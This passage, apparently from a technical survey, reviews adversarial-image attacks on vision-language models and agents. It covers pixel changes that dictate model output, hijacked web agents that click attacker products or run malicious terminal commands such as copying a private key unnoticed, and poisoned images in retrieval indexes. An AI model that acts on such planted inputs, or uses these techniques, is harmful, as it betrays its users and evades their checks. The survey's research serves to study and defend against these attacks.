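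| Model | Steering strength | Tokens | Free vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0 | 53% | 97% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 80% | 93% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 87% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 97% | 70% |

At the lower strength, optimizing free vectors worked better than searching over tokens on both models, and by a wide margin on Gemma. Some of that margin may be chance or rounding, since the token search reached 70% on Gemma when Akar ran the model at higher numerical precision. At the higher strength, the result reversed on Qwen, where free vectors often led to empty answers. Akar suspects the steering was too strong. The token search may have done better there because it couldn't match the target as closely.

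These free vectors are direct writes, so the experiment leaves out the encoder that limits an image attacker. It still confirms the rounding problem from the toy example. When Akar replaced each free vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary, none of the answers were in German.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found the same obstacle with a vector trained to stall a reasoning model. The vector was often farther from real tokens than it could be moved without the attack failing. Limiting a vector's length doesn't necessarily bring it near a real token. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) capped vectors at the average length of an ordinary embedding, but a single vector trained under this cap was still relatively far from all real tokens.

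Weak text search accounts for part of the gap in success rates, and perhaps a large part, because newer methods search much better. *Claudini* (2026) compares token-search methods designed by AI agents with 33 earlier methods, all using the same amount of computation. The task was to choose 15 input tokens that would make a model write ten random tokens. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the best earlier method had an average loss of 2.45 on new targets, even after tuning, while one of the new methods reached 0.26.

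Fifteen tokens are enough to include the ten targets and ask the model to repeat them, so this task has a solution, and the earlier methods failed because of how they searched. The new method starts with weighted mixtures of tokens and gradually narrows each mixture to a single token. This gives it some of the benefit of continuous search while still producing text.

Better candidates can also help the search. Akar searched for a single suffix that would work on many questions and, halfway through, had GPT-5.5 rewrite it as readable text. On Gemma, success on new questions rose from 73% to 97%. Rewriting the suffix gave mixed results when the goal was to stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

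GCG's 0% score on copying the user's prompt is therefore weak evidence that no 32 tokens could do it. *Claudini* compares only text attacks, so it doesn't show how much of images' lead would remain against the new methods.

The saving in computation follows more directly from continuity. An image attacker can use one gradient to adjust every pixel, whereas a token attacker has to test candidates separately. That explains why the text attack of Qi and colleagues needed 12 times as much computation with the same 32 positions. A better token search can reduce the number of steps or candidates, but the attacker still has to choose real tokens and check that they work.

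The number of positions seems to matter less for jailbreaks. It can't explain the results on MiniGPT-4, where both attacks had 32 positions. On the unmodified Chameleon, the image attack had 51 times as many positions as the GCG suffix but succeeded less often. Schwinn and colleagues' attacks with a single free vector almost always worked, which suggests that one position is enough to make a model agree to a request.

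The number of positions matters more when the attacker wants to dictate a long text, because the length of text that free vectors can dictate grows roughly in proportion to the number of vectors. Continuous search makes it practical to control more positions. By the estimate for Chameleon, the image search took about 130 times less computation per position than GCG, so an attacker who uses images can control hundreds of positions at once.

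## What an altered image can make a model do

Attackers alter images mainly to make a model perceive something that isn't in the picture, write text they have chosen, or take an action they have chosen. The third aim applies when the model runs an agent, which is software that lets a model operate a browser or a computer. An attack can achieve one of these aims and fail at another.

### What counts as success

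Let $x'$ be the altered image, $q$ the user's request and $M(x', q)$ the model's answer.

| Aim | The attack succeeds if | Example with the heron photograph |
|---|---|---|
| False perception | $M(x', q)$ is wrong, although the answer for the original image was right | The model calls the bird a stork |
| Chosen text | $M(x', q) = s$, where $s$ is the attacker's text | The model writes that the lake is closed |
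| Chosen action | The browser or computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted | The agent books the attacker's boat tour |

In *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, Paredes La Torre (2026) altered product images in a test shop and defined success as the agent buying the attacker's product. But each reported success rate is 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so it includes every other mistake. After the strongest attack, an agent running LLaVA-v1.5 bought the right product in 33.1% of 630 trials, which the paper reports as 66.9% success. With clean images, the agent had already made mistakes in 9.8% of trials, so the attack explains a drop of about 57 points in correct purchases. Some of the resulting purchases may not have been what the attacker wanted, because the search only pushed the image's vectors away from their original values, without aiming for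 any particular product.

The same attack lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by only 14 points. Two white-box attacks, which used that model's own weights, lowered it by at most 6 points, so models can differ greatly in vulnerability.

### From pixels to an action

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a web agent gets from a page to a click. The agent takes a screenshot and lists the items it could click, each with a label. The model uses both to write a response, for example that the next step is to click item 21 because it matches the product. Ordinary software then extracts the command and discards the explanation, and the browser clicks the item with that label.

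An altered image can lose its effect at several points. The browser may scale or crop it, and the agent may shrink the screenshot before the encoder divides it into patches. If the pixel changes survive, the image's vectors still have to affect the model's output more than the rest of the page does. The output must then fit the format the software expects. If the model recommends the attacker's product but writes the wrong label, the browser clicks something else. Even a correct command fails if a pop-up covers the button or the site asks for a password.

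An attack that targets only the model's perception doesn't need to control the later steps. Making the model write a chosen text requires getting each token right, because the model continues from its own output. Triggering an action can require less, since the software ignores most of the response. In the agents that Han and colleagues tested, the target responses averaged 88 tokens, but only about 10 of those tokens could affect the action.

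### False perception and the user's question

In an early study, *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) found that how far an altered image misleads a model depends heavily on what the user asks. They attacked only the image encoders of three models, so they needed the encoders' weights but not the language models'. They had each model describe a picture, then checked whether a search with that description found one of the picture's real captions. Changing pixel values by at most 8/255 cut LLaVA-1.5's score from 36.6% to 13.1% and BLIP-2's from 32.3% to 1.4%.

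The attack harmed answers to specific questions much less. On VQA v2, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 64.4%. In one example, the attack moved a photograph of two sheep away from the phrase "a photo of a sheep". LLaVA then gave wrong answers about the sheep but still answered questions about other things in the scene correctly. Accuracy fell most on questions such as what animal or colour something was, and less on questions starting with "is", "has" or "can". Guessing may explain part of this difference, because a random answer to a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

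Extra text in the prompt also helped. When Cui and colleagues added a sentence describing the correct object, LLaVA named the main object in 73.6% of attacked images, up from 48.3%. But that sentence more or less contained the answer. Under a stronger, visible attack, BLIP-2 scored 98.4% with such a sentence, slightly above its 97.7% on clean images. Cui and colleagues suspect that the model ignored the picture and repeated the description.

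### Making a model write chosen text

An attacker who knows the question and has all the model's weights can do much better. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested such a white-box attack on LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (NeurIPS 2025). When asked whether an object was in a picture that contained it, the models wrongly said no in about 99% of cases or more for images altered with ε = 4/255, compared with at most 6.7% for clean images.

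The same search can aim for any text $s$:

$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} P(s \mid q, x')$$

In Wang and colleagues' first trials, PGD failed to find images that made LLaVA write exact texts. They partly blame its projection, which abruptly cuts off any move beyond the budget, and they replaced it with a smooth function:

$$x' = l + \frac{u - l}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest values the budget allows for a pixel. The search adjusts $z$, which can be any number, and $x'$ always stays between $l$ and $u$. If the limits are 112 and 128, $z = 0$ gives 120. A second change adds momentum, which carries information from earlier gradients into each step. On Phi-3, the two changes together raised the success rate from 71% to 96% and cut the average number of steps from 104 to 26.

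In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 90.25% across combinations of five prompts, ten images and ten target texts, although the figures in their table average 90.75%. In an example from the appendix, all four models captioned a picture of pasta cooking on a stove as "Friends gathered around a pizza ready to enjoy a meal together."

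The paper does not make it entirely clear how strict the test was. It calls string matching suitable for this task, but it also gives instructions for GPT-4o to judge whether the target text had "manipulated" the answer, which could count near misses as successes. Using a model as the judge caused obvious trouble in another of the paper's tests, which aimed to make a model caption a picture instead of classifying it. The judge counted 81.4% of Phi-3's answers as successes for unaltered images.

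Bailey and colleagues used an image to make a LLaVA model write an exact sentence, whatever the user asked. Wang and colleagues later described their own attack as the first to control each output token precisely, even though Bailey's had already produced exact text. Wang and colleagues prepare each image for one known prompt, but they show that an image can also work on related questions. An image that made LLaVA name Vint Cerf as the inventor of the World Wide Web also made it name him as the Web's "father".

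They also report that longer target texts are harder to produce. Their example sentences have about a dozen words, far fewer than a single directly written vector can hold, so the experiments don't show how much text an attacker can dictate through real pixels. In one test, they tried to keep models from ending an answer before it reached 10,000 tokens, and succeeded more than 70% of the time at ε = 4/255. This requires much less control than dictating 10,000 tokens, because the attacker only has to suppress the token that ends the answer.

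### A theorem about images and synonyms

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that models are more sensitive to images than to text. It uses the certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the token that the model most often chooses under random noise. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities, under that noise, of the most common first token and the runner-up. For images with normally distributed noise of size σ, the radius is

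$$r_{\text{image}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For text, the noise replaces words with synonyms, and the radius is

$$r_{\text{text}} = \max\left\{\frac{1}{2\omega}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B},\; -\frac{1}{\omega}\ln(1 - p_A + p_B)\right\}$$

with a noise setting ω between 0 and 1. The paper concludes that $r_{\text{image}} < r_{\text{text}}$, provided that the text encoder doesn't magnify distances.

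Suppose $p_A$ is 0.8 and $p_B$ is 0.1. With σ = 0.25 and ω = 1, the radius is 0.27 for the image and 1.20 for the text, so the image has the smaller radius, as the paper predicts. With σ = 2, the image's radius grows to 2.12 and exceeds the text's. That much noise would obscure a picture whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, but the result as stated sets no limit on σ. The two radii also measure different kinds of distance, one between pixel values and the other between word embeddings.

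Even if the inequality holds for realistic noise, it covers only the first output token and compares images with synonyms. A GCG attacker can choose any token, not just synonyms. The paper's supporting experiment has the same limitation because it compares random pixel noise with synonym swaps. The success rates are better evidence than the theorem that images can control text.

### Choosing what a web agent clicks

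In an October 2026 study, Han and colleagues tested whether one altered image on a page could determine what a web agent clicks. The attacker controlled only that image, such as a product photograph or a profile picture, and couldn't change the page's code or the user's request. The attacker had white-box access to the agent's software and model beforehand, and could change each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its full range.

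The main difficulty is that the label of the attacker's item changes whenever the page is rearranged. An image that always makes the model write "click 3" fails once the item becomes number 5. Han and colleagues optimized each image on many versions of a page, with different positions and neighbouring items, and updated the target label each time. They also limited the loss to the tokens that affect the action, which raised the average success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

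Researchers tested four agent configurations on 2,250 tasks, taken from 13 public websites and a simulated shop. On the public sites, a controlled browser swapped in the altered image locally, so no other visitor saw it. They kept only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item before the attack, and counted a success only if the browser clicked the attacker's item. The average success rate was 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier method.

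The 91.9% figure comes from page layouts that Han and colleagues had used to prepare the images. On new layouts, the attack's success rate against SeeAct, one of the agents, was 2 to 8 percentage points lower. When allowed to continue after the click, SeeAct completed the attacker's purchase or booking in 86.9% of tasks, close to the 90.0% in which it had clicked the item. Most of the remaining runs stopped at a login page, a pop-up or a page that failed to load.

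Rewording the user's request lowered the attack's average success rate only from 94.1% to 89.8%. The relevance of the attacker's item to the request mattered far more. When the item was visible but irrelevant, agents chose it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time, so the attack mainly affects which item agents choose among those that would suit the user.

### Running commands on a computer

In *AgentHijack* (September 2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues set a harder goal. An image on a web page had to make an agent run a malicious terminal command during a harmless task, for example to copy a private key, delete a folder or stop a service. An attack counted as successful only if the file or service ended up in the intended state. The attacker had white-box access, prepared each image on the model it would target, and could change pixel values by about 32/255.

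The study combined 15 malicious goals, two web pages, four harmless tasks and five models, for 600 cases:

| Model | Wrote the target text | Software accepted the action | Computer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
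| All | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS appears the most vulnerable of the five models if only their text output is tested, but the attack never achieved a real effect on it. In live runs, UI-TARS often clicked the wrong place or repeated the same actions. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 full successes, so the overall rate of 20.3% does not represent a typical model.

The drop between the first two columns probably has more than one cause. The text results seem to come from stored screenshots and the others from live pages, where rendering, cropping and compression can change the image. The setup also made the attack easier in one way, because all four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal and type something.

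In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file and then returned to its assigned installation task. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would not have noticed that the file had been copied.

### Drawing attention to one product

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, avoid the problem of changing labels in another way. Their attack, from April 2026, doesn't aim for any particular output. It adjusts a product image so that the model gives it more attention than the other products on the page. The search maximises the average of

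$$\log \frac{A(t, P)}{A(t, V)}$$

where $A(t, P)$ is the attention from output token $t$ to the attacker's image and $A(t, V)$ is the attention from the same token to the whole screenshot. If the image gets 0.06 out of a total of 0.30, the ratio is 0.2. The average covers only the attention heads and tokens that draw noticeably on the picture.

The attacker needs white-box access and may change pixel values by up to 8/255, half the limit Han and colleagues used. In a mock shop with five products, four open models chose the attacker's product 83.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% when its image was unaltered. A search that directly targeted a text recommending the product reached 61.1%. Rewording the user's prompt changed the results by at most about one percentage point.

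The altered image's average share of visual attention rose from 6.4% to 21.2%, and the models nearly always chose the product that received the most attention. The search for pixel changes rewarded only attention, and the models' choices changed too. Attention may not have been the only cause, because pixels that attract attention also change what the image contributes.

All five products fitted the user's request and the shop showed no prices, so the attack influenced a choice between equally suitable products. On a mock booking site with eight listings that showed prices and ratings, success averaged 50.5%, compared with 11.2% for clean images. The attack's success ranged from 25.5% for GLM-4.6V to 89.4% for Qwen3-VL. The altered image was also smaller on the booking site, so the extra information may not be the only reason for the drop.

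### Image size, position and compression

Han and colleagues measured the effect of size separately. They built pages with four images of equal size, one of them the attacker's, and prepared a new attack for each size. The average success rate was 62.8% when the altered image filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. If LLaVA-1.5 divides a screenshot into 576 patches, these sizes correspond to about 12, 29 and 58 patches. A larger image therefore gives the attacker a larger share of the vectors, but it also shows more detail.

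Moving the image can defeat an attack prepared for a single position. In *AgentHijack*, the image produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at its original position and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. Han and colleagues, who varied the position during preparation, still reached a success rate of 85.6% when the item moved through three new positions. The failure in *AgentHijack* therefore comes more from how Liu and colleagues prepared the image than from a general weakness of such attacks.

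Compression and blur were much more damaging to Seip and Hein's attack. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's product:

| Image | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19.5% | 21.9% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| Altered | 93.3% | 82.5% | 97.7% | 75.4% |
| Altered, light blur | 58.1% | 55.1% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Altered, stronger blur | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.3% | 29.8% |
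| Altered, JPEG quality 90 | 26.3% | 24.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |
| Altered, JPEG quality 75 | 21.6% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| Prepared for JPEG quality 75 | 53.3% | 32.4% | 34.4% | 45.1% |

Saving the image as a JPEG at quality 75 removed almost all of the effect. When Seip and Hein included compression in the search, the average recovered from 22.6% to 41.3%, still about half of what the attack achieved without compression. They doubt that compression is a practical defence, partly because it changes pixels by far more than the attacker's budget allows. That objection is weak, because the budget is meant to keep people from noticing the attack and a website has no reason to stay within it. Their other concern is more serious: strong compression could make small text on a page unreadable for the agent.

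JPEG compression at the same quality weakened Han and colleagues' attack much less, reducing its success rate from 91.9% to 75.2%. Their budget was twice as large, which may explain much of the difference, but they also used different models and a different objective.

Resizing an image can also trigger an attack. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) tested 300 images of 512 × 512 pixels, with content hidden so that a model should recover it only after software shrinks the image. The attack worked mainly when the resized image was tiny, so systems that shrink images drastically are most at risk. Average success was 41 percentage points lower when the resized images were 128 pixels a side instead of 64, and it was at most 10.7% for every model at 224 pixels or more.

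### Preparing the attack on the target model

For their main results, Wang, Han, Liu, Seip and their colleagues all assume white-box access to the model they attack. This is realistic if someone deploys an open-weight model unchanged. But a seller who uploads a product photograph usually can't know which model a customer's agent runs.

An altered image can lose much of its effect when the attacker guesses the wrong model. Han and colleagues' images worked in only 4.5% to 23.8% of cases on models from other families, and Wang and colleagues list poor transfer as a limitation of their attack. Attackers can reduce this risk by preparing one image on several models at once. Seip and Hein did this with three models, and the image still worked on each of them, though it scored about 5 to 24 points lower than an image made for that model alone.

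## Poisoned images and documents in a retrieval index

An attacker can plant an altered image or document in a collection that a retrieval system searches, such as a company's files or pages from the web. The system may then retrieve it in any conversation on that topic, so one entry can reach many users. But the poisoned entry must rank high enough in the search results for the model to receive it.

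### Two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions for a successful attack, and later work such as *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) still uses them. The retrieval condition requires the system to pick the poisoned entry for the victim's question. The generation condition requires the entry to change the answer once the model has it. If $q$ is the question, $D$ the collection, $p$ the poisoned entry, $R_k$ the $k$ entries that the search returns and $a^*$ the attacker's answer, the attack needs

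$$p \in R_k(q, D \cup \{p\}) \quad \text{and} \quad M(q, R_k) = a^*$$

A poisoned text must match the question and also support the false answer, and these conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would match perfectly but give the model no false information. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition. On the Natural Questions dataset, they added five such texts per question to about 2.7 million genuine ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. They had no access to the retriever or the language model. An image is harder to divide in this way, because the same pixels affect both the search and the answer.

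### How an altered image overtakes a useful one

The retriever turns the question and every entry into vectors and usually compares them by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\| \, \|d\|}$$

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the question "Which birds nest on this lake?" has the vector (0.6, 0.8). The collection contains a useful photograph of a heron on its nest, and the attacker adds a picture of a parked car.

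| Image | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Heron on its nest | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| Parked car, original | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Parked car, altered | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |

A system that retrieves one image would return the heron before the attack and the car after it. The attacker can use PGD to find the pixel changes that maximize the altered image's similarity to the question. This requires access to the retriever's weights but not the language model's.

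Many systems also store a caption or tags with each image and use them in the search. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, write the combined score as

$$\text{score} = \alpha \, (q \cdot d_{\text{image}}) + (1 - \alpha)(q \cdot d_{\text{text}})$$

where α is the weight of the image. Suppose that the car has an accurate caption with a similarity of 0.60 and that the heron's caption scores 0.80. With α = 0.75, the altered car scores 0.87 and still beats the heron's 0.80. With α = 0.5, it scores 0.78 and loses. An honest caption can therefore hold back an altered image.

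ColPali, a retriever for document pages, keeps many vectors for each page. As *Towards High-Performance Multimodal Discovery* (2026) explains, it finds the page vector most similar to each question vector, then combines these maxima into one score:

$$S(q, d) = \sum_i \max_j \, (q_i \cdot d_j)$$

A page scores well only if it has a good match for most parts of the question, so an attacker can't rely on a single vector.

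### Three routes from the index to the model

Whether a poisoned entry attacks the language model's activations depends on the form in which the system passes it on.

| Entry | How an attacker can influence the search | What the language model receives | Type of attack at the generation step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Choose words with a suitable vector | Text tokens | Token-level |
| Image, replaced by a caption | Alter pixels to change the caption or the image's search vector | Caption tokens | Token-level |
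| Image, passed on as an image | Alter pixels to change the search vector | Image vectors | Activation-level |

An attacker can target the retriever's embedding on all three routes, but the system uses that embedding only to rank entries. (This table excludes RETRO and REFRAG, which give the model encoded text.) On the caption route, an attacker can use an altered image to target the captioning model's activations, but the answering model receives only words, which a filter can check. When the system passes on the image itself, altered pixels can affect the answering model in ways that do not appear in any caption.

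### One set of pixels for two objectives

Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attacked systems that store each page of a document as a screenshot. Their attacker adds one image to the collection and, in the strongest version, has the weights of both the retriever and the answering model. The search minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = \lambda_R L_R + \lambda_G L_G$$

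The retrieval loss $L_R$ falls as the image becomes more similar to the targeted questions and less similar to other questions. The generation loss $L_G$ falls as the model becomes more likely to give the attacker's answers to targeted questions and correct answers to the rest. The weights $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_G$ set the balance between the two losses.

The test used a collection of 1,000 pages, one targeted question, and pixel changes of at most 8/255. The ranges below cover three answering models. CLIP is a widely used general encoder for images and text, while ColPali and GME are newer retrievers whose training included document pages.

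| Retriever | Altered page ranked first | Altered page in top five | Similarity of the answer to the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% | 0.89–1.00 |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 80–100% | 0.55–0.80 |
| GME | 60–80% | 100% | 0.97–1.00 |

Each figure averages only five runs, so 40% means two successes. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model always received the altered page, whether or not the search would have found it. The table therefore doesn't give a success rate for the whole attack.

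Shereen and colleagues suggest that answers were less similar to the target with ColPali and GME because the search couldn't balance the two objectives. That explanation fits the ColPali results, but the GME results are as good as those for CLIP.

Other pages in the prompt also weakened the attack. With CLIP and SmolVLM, the smallest family of answering models, an image prepared to be the only retrieved page lost its effect when the system retrieved five pages, and the similarity fell from 1.00 to −0.05. Preparing the image for five pages raised the similarity to 0.57 with CLIP, but the attack still failed with ColPali and GME.

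### One image for many questions

An attacker who doesn't know what users will ask can aim at the average of many questions. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, computed

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q_i}{\|q_i\|}$$

from 100 sample queries and altered an image, within a budget of 16/255, to bring its vector close to $c$. In a collection of 5,000 photographs, this one image ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 queries. The most frequently retrieved ordinary image ranked first for only 102. This experiment covers only the retrieval condition, because no language model answered the queries.

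Shereen and colleagues tried to meet both conditions for every possible question. Their altered page ranked first for 90% to 98% of the questions they hadn't used to prepare it when the retriever was CLIP. It never ranked first with ColPali or GME. Without an attack, CLIP was also the least accurate of the three, ranking a relevant page first for only 21% of questions, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME.

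The difference probably comes partly from how the retrievers arrange their vectors. CLIP puts text and images in separate regions, so an image altered to fall in the region of the questions can outrank all ordinary pages. ColPali and GME have hardly any gap between text and images. ColPali's scoring rule also helps it resist the attack. When the researchers replaced the maximum in its score with an average, the altered page ranked first for 25% of questions.

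*MM-PoisonRAG* (2025) reports that a single poisoned entry reduced a system's accuracy to 0% across all questions. Shereen and colleagues point out that this work also attacked older encoders such as CLIP and paired the image with text in each entry, which makes the attack easier. Most of the evidence that one image can take over a whole index therefore comes from retrievers that developers of new document systems have good reason to avoid.

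An attacker can also target a group of questions, rather than a single question or all of them. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted medical images into 40 clusters and altered one image to match the centre of each. The poisoned entries made up less than 1% of the collection. The images only had to be retrieved, because each came with a medical report that contained the misinformation. Models often corrected obvious errors, so the reports changed matters of judgement, such as how severe a finding was.

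On yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, the attack lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from an average of 89.6% to 77.9% on one dataset when the retriever was CLIP. On another dataset, accuracy barely changed, falling from 37.8% to 36.8%.

### Pushing useful evidence out

A poisoned entry can spoil an answer without containing anything false. *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) altered images unrelated to the question so that the retriever returned them instead of useful entries. The attacker submits only images, and the system writes the captions. The attacker knows the question and has the weights of the retriever's image encoder and of the captioning model, but no access to the answering model.

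The main part of the loss is

$$L_r = \max(0,\; b + \kappa - s)$$

where $s$ is the similarity between the altered image and the question, $b$ is the score of the best genuine entry, and κ is an extra margin. (This κ is unrelated to Fort's attack multiplier.) The margin compensates for the accurate caption, which would otherwise pull the entry down as in the example of the car. Two further terms penalise changes to the caption and visible changes to the image.

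Ju and colleagues tested the attack on InfoSeek, a set of questions about photographs, with a collection of 481,782 images and texts. The system retrieved three entries for each of 1,000 questions, and the attacker added three images per question. Averaged over three retrievers and four answering models, accuracy was 17.4% without retrieval, 30.4% with clean retrieval and 17.2% after poisoning. The attack removed the benefit of retrieval, leaving accuracy about the same as without retrieval.

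The paper's average success rate of 77.6% sounds more dramatic because it covers only questions that a model answered wrongly without retrieval and correctly with it. For one retriever-model pair, only 35 of the 1,000 questions qualified under one of the two scoring methods.

FAIRP's success depends heavily on the number of poisoned images. In one test with the SigLIP encoder and a search that ignored captions, a single altered image always reached the top three results, but the attack succeeded only 22.8% of the time. With three altered images, it succeeded 95.2% of the time. A single irrelevant image still leaves two places for useful evidence, while three can fill them all. FAIRP is therefore mainly an attack on the retriever. The altered images also reach the answering model as vectors, but they don't need to steer it for the attack to succeed.

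Unaltered images and images with random noise never reached the top three, so the result depends on the optimised pixel changes. It also depends on how much weight the score gives captions. Ju and colleagues reused their images on questions from WebQA, another collection of questions about images. The altered images reached the top three for 85% to 98% of questions when the score ignored captions, but for only 18% to 27% when captions and images had equal weight.

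Keeping captions correct only slightly reduced the attack's success rate. When BLIP handled both search and captioning, the caption term raised the share of captions that stayed exactly the same from 1.8% to 73.2%, while the success rate, as judged by a language model, fell from 54.8% to 52.6%. This may be possible because the two tasks depend on somewhat different parts of a picture. The regions each task was most sensitive to overlapped by 30.9%, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

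Attackers don't need the exact wording of a question, since 84.4% of successful attacks still worked after the question was reworded. Images prepared for a whole category of questions succeeded in 51.6% of eligible cases. JPEG compression at quality 85 stopped only 7 of 100 successful attacks, and slightly shrinking the images and then enlarging them again stopped 26. Using a different retriever was a much greater obstacle, because altered images reached the top three results in only 3% of cases on a retriever they weren't made for.

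### Details that matter only for the question

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts false evidence into the image itself, in a detail that a caption is likely to leave out. For example, a caption for a photograph of a rooster will usually describe the bird and its surroundings, so it can stay the same if an attacker adds a toe. The extra toe matters when a user asks how many toes a rooster has and the model attends to the feet.

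The attacker knows the question in advance and adds one image, but has no access to the system and can't write any of its text. One AI model plans an edit that would make a chosen wrong answer look right, a second edits a relevant photograph, and the first model checks the result. This worked on the first attempt for 73% of 6,046 questions from WebQA.

Liang and colleagues attacked two kinds of system. One searches captions, and the other compares the question with the images directly. Both give the answering model only the image, so the attack is activation-level at the generation step. In the system that searches captions, a filter may find nothing wrong with the caption, but the model never reads it.

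One study placed each of 1,260 edited images in a collection of 30,000 everyday photographs. The search ranked the edited image first in 57% to 88% of cases, depending on the system and the collection. The whole attack succeeded in 40.2% to 65.4% of cases across six answering models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when a model could answer correctly without an image, the edited image made it give the attacker's answer 62.4% of the time. Once the model had the image, colour changes succeeded most often (86.9%) and layout changes least often (53.9%).

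The retrieval results probably overstate the danger for a collection that contains other relevant images. The questions came from WebQA, while the everyday photographs came from other datasets, so an edited picture of a rare bird may have been the only picture of that bird. If the collection also contained the original photograph, the two would have similar vectors and the search could return either. Retrieving three images instead of one lowered success at the generation step only from 70.6% to 63.1%, but the two extra images may have been largely irrelevant to the question.

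The attacker doesn't need gradients or have to keep the perturbation small. Like an image of readable text, this attack counts as activation-level because of how it enters the model, but it resembles a doctored photograph more than an adversarial example. It also can't change the answer to every question. Ju and colleagues found that 801 of their 1,000 questions concerned facts that aren't visible, such as when a building was built.

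### Leaving the image alone

Edemacu and Shokri did the reverse and changed only the text attached to an image. Their attack suits sites that control their pictures but let users edit captions or tags. It looks for a text $t$ that solves

$$\max_t \; q \cdot f(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_{\text{image}} \cdot f(t) \ge \tau$$

where $f$ is the text encoder and τ is the lowest acceptable match between text and image. Because text can't change in tiny steps, a language model writes many candidates that contain the false claim. The attacker discards those that match the image poorly and keeps the one closest to the question. Edemacu and Shokri assume no knowledge of the retriever, but this selection requires an encoder of some kind, so the attacker needs at least a substitute.

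The answering model receives the false caption as tokens beside a genuine image, so this is a token-level attack at the generation step. On 2,511 WebQA questions, with CLIP as the retriever, the poisoned caption ranked in the top two 89.1% of the time, and LLaVA's accuracy fell from 38.3% to 7.9%. On 230 MultimodalQA questions, where the system retrieved only one entry, the poisoned caption was retrieved 40.4% of the time, and accuracy fell from 59.6% to 41.3%. Checking whether caption and image matched didn't help, because poisoned captions matched their images about as well as genuine ones did.

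The paper's highest success rate, 91.6%, is less informative because it comes from a SigLIP setup that found the right image for only 15.2% of questions even without an attack. The measure also counts any answer that appears in the poisoned caption as a success, even if the system never retrieved that caption. With SigLIP on WebQA, the search found the poisoned caption for 11.4% of questions, yet the reported success rate was about 25%.

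### What images add to text poisoning

Images don't seem to make poisoning more effective in general. PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate with text is higher than any of Vis-Poison's, although the datasets and the number of poisoned entries differ. The advantage of images is that less of the attack appears as readable text. When Liang and colleagues applied the same text checks to several attacks, the checks blocked 22.8% of the captions for their edited images but every entry from PoisonedEye, an earlier attack that pairs images with written instructions.

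Images matter most where the attacker can't write the accompanying text. Earlier attacks succeeded only 2.3% of the time when Ju and colleagues adapted them to a system that writes its own captions.

Text can also be written so that a retriever returns it for many different questions. Zou and colleagues describe earlier work that did this with strings of meaningless characters, but the strings looked suspicious and did not make the model give an answer the attacker chose. At least with an older retriever, an altered image can be returned for as many questions and still look like an ordinary picture.

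Meeting both conditions remains the main difficulty, and most of these attacks don't rely on pixel changes alone to do it. Yang and colleagues put the false content in the text, FAIRP only displaces useful evidence, and Vis-Poison starts from a picture that already matches the question. Shereen and colleagues used small pixel changes for both purposes, but they needed the weights of both models, and their image often failed to rank first with the newer retrievers.

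## Reused document caches that carry an attacker's influence

Some serving systems allow an attacker to corrupt a document's KV cache without changing the document. This can happen when a server computes the cache with hostile text preceding the document in the context, then reuses it for another user. A person who inspects a poisoned index entry may notice its false or irrelevant content, but in this attack the document itself is genuine.

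### Why the same passage can have different keys and values

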